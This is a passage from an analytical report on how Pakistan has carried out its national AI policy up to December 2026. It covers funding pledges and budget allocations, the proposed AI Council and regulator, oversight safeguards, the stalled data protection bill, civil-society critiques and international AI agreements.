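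The most concrete progress so far is for government offices. Bilal (2026) reported in July, in *Govt to Upgrade AI Infrastructure Across Public Sector in 3-Year Plan*, that the state-owned National Telecommunication Corporation had signed a three-year agreement with Data Vault Pakistan. The corporation will install Nvidia chips in its own data centres and run freely available models there, including Llama 3.1 and Kimi K2, so that sensitive data stay in Pakistan. This fits the policy's plan to upgrade state data centres. The service is for government bodies, so it does not help the 100 or 150 academic institutions. Bilal does not say how many chips the corporation will install, so the service's capacity is hard to judge.

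### The $1 billion pledge and the Rs283 billion programme

Ignite's 30% was too small to pay for a national computing network. On 9 February 2026, at the opening of Indus AI Week, Sharif pledged to invest $1 billion in AI by 2030. The software industry's association, P@SHA, formally backed the plan, according to The News' *Govt unveils $1bn national AI investment plan* (2026).

PhoneWorld's *Govt Unveils $1bn National AI Plan, Rs70bn Digital Connectivity Push in PSDP* describes another MoITT proposal, a National AI Ecosystem Development Programme to run from 2026 to 2031. The programme would pay for data centres in big cities, a national language model trained on local data, scholarships, mass training and investment in start-ups. The proposal covers much of the approved policy and includes a cost.

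The amount for the first year, 2026–27, then shrank at each stage of the budget.

| Stage | First-year amount | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| MoITT's proposal | Rs28.8 billion | 10% |
| Budget working paper, early June 2026 | Rs1 billion | 0.35% |
| Proposed allocation, late June 2026 | Rs185 million | 0.07% |

ProPakistani's *Govt’s Flagship Rs. 283 Billion AI Program Gets Just Rs. 1 Billion* (2026) gives the second figure and reports that half of the Rs1 billion was to be foreign assistance and that the government had not yet approved the programme. Dunya News' *Pakistan plans Rs283b AI ecosystem programme* (2026) gives the third. Rs283 billion is about 1,500 times a yearly spend of Rs185 million.

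That comparison is somewhat unfair, because new projects in Pakistan can start with a token sum that gives them a place in the budget. In the same year's development budget, the Planning Commission gave Rs10 million, or 0.16% of the total cost, to a Rs6.3 billion project to automate post offices. According to the budget's preface, the government strictly controlled new schemes because it already had so many unfinished ones to pay for.

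The later years look harder to fund. Rs283 billion spread evenly over five years is nearly Rs57 billion a year, almost three times the IT division's entire development budget of Rs19.58 billion for 2026–27. The government would have to expand that budget greatly or find foreign lenders and donors for most of the cost.

Some AI money for 2026–27 is outside the Rs283 billion programme. A separate National Artificial Intelligence Advancement Initiative received Rs524.64 million, nearly three times the programme's first-year amount, according to ProPakistani's *Govt Sets Aside Rs. 16.29 Billion for IT Parks, AI and Startups* (2026). In October the government told the Senate that this initiative was already under way and called the Rs283 billion programme "upcoming". The budget proposals also included Rs1 billion for the prime minister's schemes on start-ups, specialised IT training and venture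 capital, according to Business Recorder's *IT & Telecom projects likely to get Rs20bn in budget FY2026-27*, though not all of that would go to AI.

The $1 billion pledge and the Rs283 billion programme are probably the same money. At the exchange rate in MoITT's proposal, Rs283 billion is about $980 million, and the two cover almost the same period. The news sites PhoneWorld and Nukta both describe the programme as costing $1 billion. The main evidence that they are separate is that Khawaja included connectivity when she described the pledge in November, whereas MoITT had proposed a separate Rs70 billion plan for broadband and mobile networks. The October statement to the Senate mentioned both the pledge and the programme without explaining how they were related.

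Adding the two $1 billion figures together would be a mistake until an official explains whether they refer to the same money. If they do, the first-year allocation for a $1 billion pledge was about $640,000.

### Arguments over feasibility

The Digital Rights Foundation called the short- and medium-term targets "overly ambitious" and in some cases impractical, citing the aim of making 90% of internet users aware of AI by 2026. It pointed out that eight months of 2025 had already passed with little sign of progress. The record since then supports its criticism, at least on the fund and the centres, which both had 2026 deadlines.

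In *New toy, old system*, published in September, Sheikh (2026) thought that the government was rushing towards advanced technology while public offices still relied on paper files, handwritten registers and outdated software. Sheikh, a gender policy analyst, accepted that the promise to train a million people was not meaningless, but argued that the supporting institutions were unfinished. The Pakistan Digital Authority, a new state body for digital planning, was still advertising in August for an adviser to help write standards for responsible AI use. Paper records are a practical problem for the policy because the centres are supposed to train models on Pakistani data.

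IANS's *Pakistan lacks resources, mechanisms to achieve its ambitious AI plans* (2026) makes some of the same points. It is weaker evidence because IANS is an Indian agency summarising another outlet's report, and the article compares Pakistan unfavourably with India.

The government has partly conceded Sheikh's point. In October a minister said that the real question was what had to be in place before AI could safely serve every citizen, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan building digital infrastructure to support inclusive, trusted AI services* (2026). Khawaja gave a fuller answer in a November speech. She said that internet speeds had risen 60% in two and a half years, that fibre lines now passed more than six million homes, up from fewer than three million, and that Pakistan had introduced 5G. She also mentioned a pilot system for exchanging data between public bodies, a planned 8.5-megawatt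 data centre and two business groups considering investments.

The network figures are the strongest part of this answer because they describe completed work that online training depends on. The foundation asked who will sit on the fund committee and how it will choose projects, and the figures do not cover either question.

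## Oversight and ethics rules since July 2025

The approved policy provides for several new bodies, including the fund committee. The AI Council, which is above the committee, would review progress, bring the federal and provincial governments together, guide the fund's spending and issue ethics guidelines. A policy implementation cell inside MoITT would do the daily work, and the AI Directorate would be the regulator.

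### A council of officials

The Council has 11 official members, including the IT minister, who chairs it. The others are the top civil servants of the IT, science and planning ministries, the heads of the Higher Education Commission and the Pakistan Digital Authority, MoITT's senior official for digital and emerging technology, and the chief secretaries of the four provinces. Academia, industry, civil society and citizen advocacy groups get one expert each, and sectors such as health care and farming get an unspecified number of seats.

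Outside groups have a much smaller share of the seats on the Council than they would have had on the draft's steering committee, where government would have held only a quarter. MoITT alone now has three seats, and outside experts have four. There is a reasonable case for the change, because most of the policy depends on action by ministries and provinces, and a chief secretary can give orders to a provincial department. But the Council also has to judge the results, and most of its members would be judging their own work.

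MoITT also dropped the draft's three-yearly review and set no meeting schedule for the Council. Instead, it listed performance indicators for each pillar, without baselines or targets. One indicator is a reduction in data breaches, but Pakistan has no general law that makes companies report breaches, so a falling count could just mean that fewer companies reported them.

The policy mentions an AI ethics board once, in the introduction to the awareness pillar, as an example of an independent body that can guarantee compliance with international norms. MoITT gave it no members, powers or deadline.

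### Safeguards without deadlines

On paper, the Ministry of IT and Telecom offered much more protection in the approved policy than in the draft, which had no penalties or complaints procedure. Most of the safeguards are in one clause on transparency and human oversight. The government could apply some safeguards to its own offices by order, but others, including any that bind private companies, would need an act of parliament.

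| Safeguard | Scope in the policy | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Critical operations, especially in "high-risk scenarios" | Only for private companies |
| Public register | AI systems used by public bodies | No |
| Impact assessments | High-impact systems, such as advanced models | Only for private companies |
| Third-party audits | Decisions made by AI | Only for private companies |
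| Redress | "Unwarranted outcomes" | Yes, for a right that courts would enforce |
| Penalties | Breaches of ethical and security standards | Yes |

The action matrix lists none of these safeguards, so none has a deadline or a lead body. It includes an awareness campaign that would reach 200 people a year.

The public register is the easiest measure to introduce first because it would apply only to public bodies and cost little. Citizens could use it to see which offices use AI to make decisions about them. The clause has no exemption for the police or the security agencies. MoITT does not appear to have published a register.

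On generative AI, the directorate would issue guidelines on disinformation, privacy breaches and fake news. It would also take measures against copyright infringement, but those listed are mild: encouraging licensed training data, credit for creators and tools to verify content. The Centres of Excellence would write guidelines for universities, including changes to student assessment.

MoITT was stricter about open-source AI. It wanted "enforceable rules and standards", with audits of banks, security agencies and other organisations that hold sensitive data. These audits matter more now that the National Telecommunication Corporation plans to run open-source models for government offices.

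### The sandbox and its two targets

The policy sets two different targets for the regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI products under supervision. The security pillar calls for at least 20 companies to benefit by 2027, while the infrastructure pillar and the action matrix call for at least 50 by the same year. The target of 20 is carried over from the draft, with a later deadline.

The matrix makes the Securities and Exchange Commission of Pakistan responsible for setting up the sandbox by 2026. This is a sensible choice because the commission already runs a sandbox of its own, but its limited reach is a problem. A company testing a diagnostic tool in a hospital would also need the cooperation of health regulators, and the policy does not explain how several regulators would share one sandbox.

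The policy does not specify the sandbox's legal status, how data will be protected during trials or who is liable if a trial goes wrong, as the Digital Rights Foundation objected. Sandboxes usually attract companies by relaxing rules, but Pakistan has few AI rules to relax, so the sandbox's main use would be to show regulators what rules they need. Regulators could learn from a trial that harmed someone, but the injured person would still need to know whom to sue.

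### What MoITT took out

The directorate has lost many of the 2023 draft duties listed in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Khan and Khan, 2025), including those covering the monitoring of AI agents, people's control over their data and the division of liability. It keeps its work on generative AI and helps write governance frameworks. With the centres, it also helps public bodies and companies adopt AI, so it would still promote the industry it regulates.

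The new promise of redress is weaker without the liability clause. The clause was crude, but it addressed the need to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm.

MoITT also removed the draft's clause on computer vision for detecting people. The approved policy still lists policing among its priority uses, alongside access to justice and disaster management, so the removal does not amount to a retreat from police surveillance. Golra and Khalid report no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for the people using it.

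### The data protection law

The action matrix names the data protection commission (NCPDP) as the lead body for setting up the AI Directorate, a department of the commission, by the end of December 2026. Parliament has not yet passed the law that would create the commission.

The matrix also makes the commission responsible for providing Pakistani data to train 100 commercial models a year. This target would give the commission, as a data protection authority, a reason to approve data sharing that it ought to question.

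MoITT finished consulting on its 2023 data protection bill, but the bill had not passed either house by March 2026, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). The bill would let people refuse decisions based solely on automated processing, require companies to report breaches within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $2 million.

MoITT itself opposed the most recent attempt to pass a data protection law, a private member's bill in the Senate. *Why Pakistan Is Stalling On Data Protection* (Amanat, 2026) reports that the ministry objected on procedural grounds. The sponsor had not consulted the law and finance divisions, and the bill would have spent federal money. MoITT preferred a government bill and was working on a new draft.

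Amanat, a lawyer, suspects that the underlying reason for the delay is that state agencies want to keep their access to citizens' data. Earlier drafts exempted public bodies, which fits this explanation, but it is hard to prove. Foreign technology companies also lobbied against the bill's rules on storing data in Pakistan, and a ministry short of time could have delayed the bill without any such motive.

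Pakistan still had no data protection law in late August 2026, when Khan (2026), in *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law*, urged parliament to pass the 2023 text. Khan cited a government inquiry that reportedly found that the details of 2.7 million people in the national identity database were compromised between 2019 and 2023. Parliament does not appear to have passed the law by early December 2026.

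Even if the bill passed quickly, there would be no regulator soon. The Global Legal Post describes a version of the bill under which the government could wait up to two years to bring the law into force. The government would then have six months to create the commission, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Pakistan*. If the final law kept both periods, a bill passed in December 2026 might not lead to a commission until mid-2029, and the directorate would come after that.

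One AI bill is also before parliament. A senator introduced the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2024, and it went to the Senate's committee on information technology. The Chambers guide still listed it there in March 2026, but this is weak evidence because the guide repeats its 2025 wording and still presents the 2023 draft as Pakistan's AI policy. Still, there is no sign that the bill has advanced.

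### The Digital Rights Foundation's analysis

The foundation's main objection in August 2025 was that the policy does not sort AI systems by risk. The EU's AI Act has four levels of risk and bans some uses, including social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour. The foundation wanted Pakistan to adopt a similar system and to ban the use of people's facial features for surveillance or profiling without their consent.

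MoITT used the terms "high-risk", "high-impact" and "critical" without defining them, so a police force could decide for itself that none of them applied to its face-matching software. Even without a new law, MoITT could have listed uses that government bodies must avoid.

The foundation also criticised the policy for not defining terms such as "disinformation" and "fake news". It feared that officials could use these terms, and the policy's aim of promoting "local narratives", to restrict legitimate speech. The country's cybercrime law poses a greater danger, though. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, it already sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for deliberately spreading "false or fake" information likely to cause fear or unrest. Guidelines from the directorate could not create a new offence, but they might influence what the police and platforms treat as fake.

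The foundation also listed "public safety" as a vague phrase, but the phrase does not appear in the approved policy. The example probably came from the foundation's work on the 2023 draft.

The foundation correctly found no legal basis, voting rules, quorum or procedure for appointing members for the Council. How much these gaps matter depends on the Council's task. A committee can coordinate ministries under a government notification, which the foundation accepted as one possible legal basis, but it would need an act of parliament to fine a company or order a private developer to open its records.

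The foundation wanted the Council to be independent of the state and to assess the policy's effects on human rights. Independence would help with that assessment but would make the Council worse at getting ministries and provinces to act. Two separate bodies would be better, and the ethics board, which has not been formed, is an obvious candidate for the human rights work.

The foundation's warning about the provinces has proved the most accurate. It noted that Pakistan's constitution gives them considerable autonomy and that the policy has no procedure for settling disputes with the federal government. MoITT gave the chief secretaries seats on the Council, but this helps only if the Council meets and the provinces want to take part. By February 2026 the provinces had not formally replied to the federal government's request for input, according to MoITT sources quoted in Dawn's *Implementation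 of AI policy falters months after approval* (2026). Much of the policy cannot go ahead without the provinces, because education and health care are largely their responsibility.

Some of the foundation's criticism goes too far. The foundation said the policy has no redress for harmful AI under the pillar on industry and government, although the security pillar calls for redress. It also listed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics among the frameworks to which the policy makes no explicit commitment, but one of the policy's ethical objectives names that recommendation, as the foundation acknowledged a few pages later.

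Its environmental criticism is stronger, because the policy mentions protecting ecosystems several times but requires no environmental assessment for data centres. Dawn also reported that data centres were expanding quickly and that the government had designated no authority to oversee them.

### The case for light rules

MoITT argued briefly for a light policy. It wanted "agile regulatory arrangements" and planned to adapt the law to the technology through sandbox tests and discussion with companies. This argument has some merit, because a ministry can revise a policy without a vote in parliament, and detailed rules written in 2025 would have had to cover AI systems that changed greatly within a year. Small Pakistani companies would also find it harder to comply with such rules than large foreign ones would.

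The Asia Internet Coalition made a related argument against the data protection bill in 2023, and Amanat reports that companies and investors still see the bill's storage rules as a deterrent.

Khan disagrees that weaker rules are better for business. Foreign banks and hospitals often need legal protection for personal data before they send it abroad, so Pakistani software companies can face extra contract terms or lose the work. Pakistan exports about $4.5 billion of IT services a year and wants to reach $25 billion within five years. Khan does not estimate how much business has already been lost, but the reasoning is sound for companies that handle foreign clients' personal data.

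The argument for flexibility is stronger for rules on AI models than for data protection, because consent, breach notices and a right to complain do not depend on which model a company uses. MoITT could have kept its AI rules light and still backed a data protection law.

### What existed by December 2026

In February 2026, ProPakistani's *Govt Forms Pakistan’s First-Ever AI Council to Guide Policy, Funding* (2026) reported that MoITT had asked for nominations to the Council and received most of them, but that the government had not yet formally notified the Council. The headline implied that the Council already existed.

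The next day, The Express Tribune's *Foreign experts to join AI council* (2026) reported that the government had decided to change the Council's membership because it did not want the traditional bureaucracy to dominate, and that it planned to add international AI experts. Profit's *Government plans inclusion of international experts in National AI Council* (2026) relayed the same report and added that the Council had yet to be formally constituted.

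Six months after approving the Council, the government had thus accepted part of the criticism of it. Foreign specialists could improve the Council's technical advice, but they would not make up for the seats Pakistani civil society had lost since the draft.

The Council probably did not exist in early December. Pakistani newspapers confirm that the government had not established it as of February. In September, IANS relayed a claim by the European Times that this was still the case, but the article may only have repeated the February news, so it is weak evidence for the months in between. Radio Pakistan's account of the government's October answer to the Senate mentions "responsible AI governance" but not the Council, and MoITT does not appear to have announced the Council's formation since.

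The implementation cell doesn't need a new law or outside nominees, but MoITT does not appear to have announced its launch. The foundation complained that the policy leaves out how the ministry would choose the cell's staff and what qualifications they would need.

The Pakistan Digital Authority has taken on some of the work planned for the directorate. Parliament created the Authority through the Digital Nation Pakistan Act of 2025, and its role includes standards and compliance for data governance and AI, according to the OECD's *Pakistan Digital Authority (PDA)* (2026). Unlike the Council and the directorate, it has a legal basis.

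MoITT relied on the authority again in its Data Governance Policy of 2026. Under it, citizens may find out who in government has looked at their data and have the data corrected or deleted. Ullah (2026), in *A data policy without a spine*, praised these rights but pointed out that nobody had the legal power to enforce them. The authority would write the rules, check compliance and settle disputes between ministries, although it was barely a year old and not independent of the government. Ullah, a practising lawyer, still thought the policy was worth keeping as a guide for later law.

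Khawaja described a technical version of the same protections in Seoul in October, Dunya News reported. A new identity system would record citizens' consent, and a national exchange called WASL would encrypt and log every data transfer between public bodies. The logs would make misuse easier to detect, but a citizen who found it would still need an independent body to complain to.

In December, the government also amended the Rules of Business, which set out how federal bodies must work with each other. These bodies must now consult MoITT before making decisions on AI, cybersecurity and the protection of government data. Malik (2026) reported the change on 5 December in *Pakistan Requires Federal Agencies to Consult IT Ministry on AI*. MoITT had cited the same rules when it opposed the private member's data protection bill.

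The amendment lets MoITT learn about government AI systems before they start running, and the ministry could use that information to build the public register. But the rule requires only consultation with the ministry, not its approval. It also covers only federal bodies, so it excludes provincial police forces and private companies.

### International commitments

Progress has been easier to see under the policy's international pillar. MoITT planned agreements with leading AI countries, joint research centres and participation in global forums. The action matrix sets a 2026 deadline for establishing partnerships but no minimum number, so almost any agreement would meet the target.

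Pakistan became one of 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to *Pakistan joins new global AI body as founding member* (Ijaz, 2026). The foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate on 27 October that about fifty members had joined the China-led organisation and that Pakistan had signed its founding document. The organisation would be based in Shanghai, and Dar expected its council to first meet in mid-December. He described its aims as transparency, openness and cooperation in AI.

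Dar had also backed the initiative in September, when he called for human control over AI and welcomed the first UN dialogue on AI governance, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). His call for human control matches the approved policy's clause on human oversight, but Pakistan has not yet turned that clause into rules for its public bodies.

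Membership may bring Pakistan training, research partners or technology. The Digital Rights Foundation had warned that joint projects could send health, financial or biometric data abroad without a data protection law to govern its use. This risk applies equally to partnerships with China. The foundation also pointed to the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is open to countries outside Europe. Countries that join must pass laws to implement it and accept outside monitoring, so joining would commit Pakistan to the kind of legislation it has so far put off.
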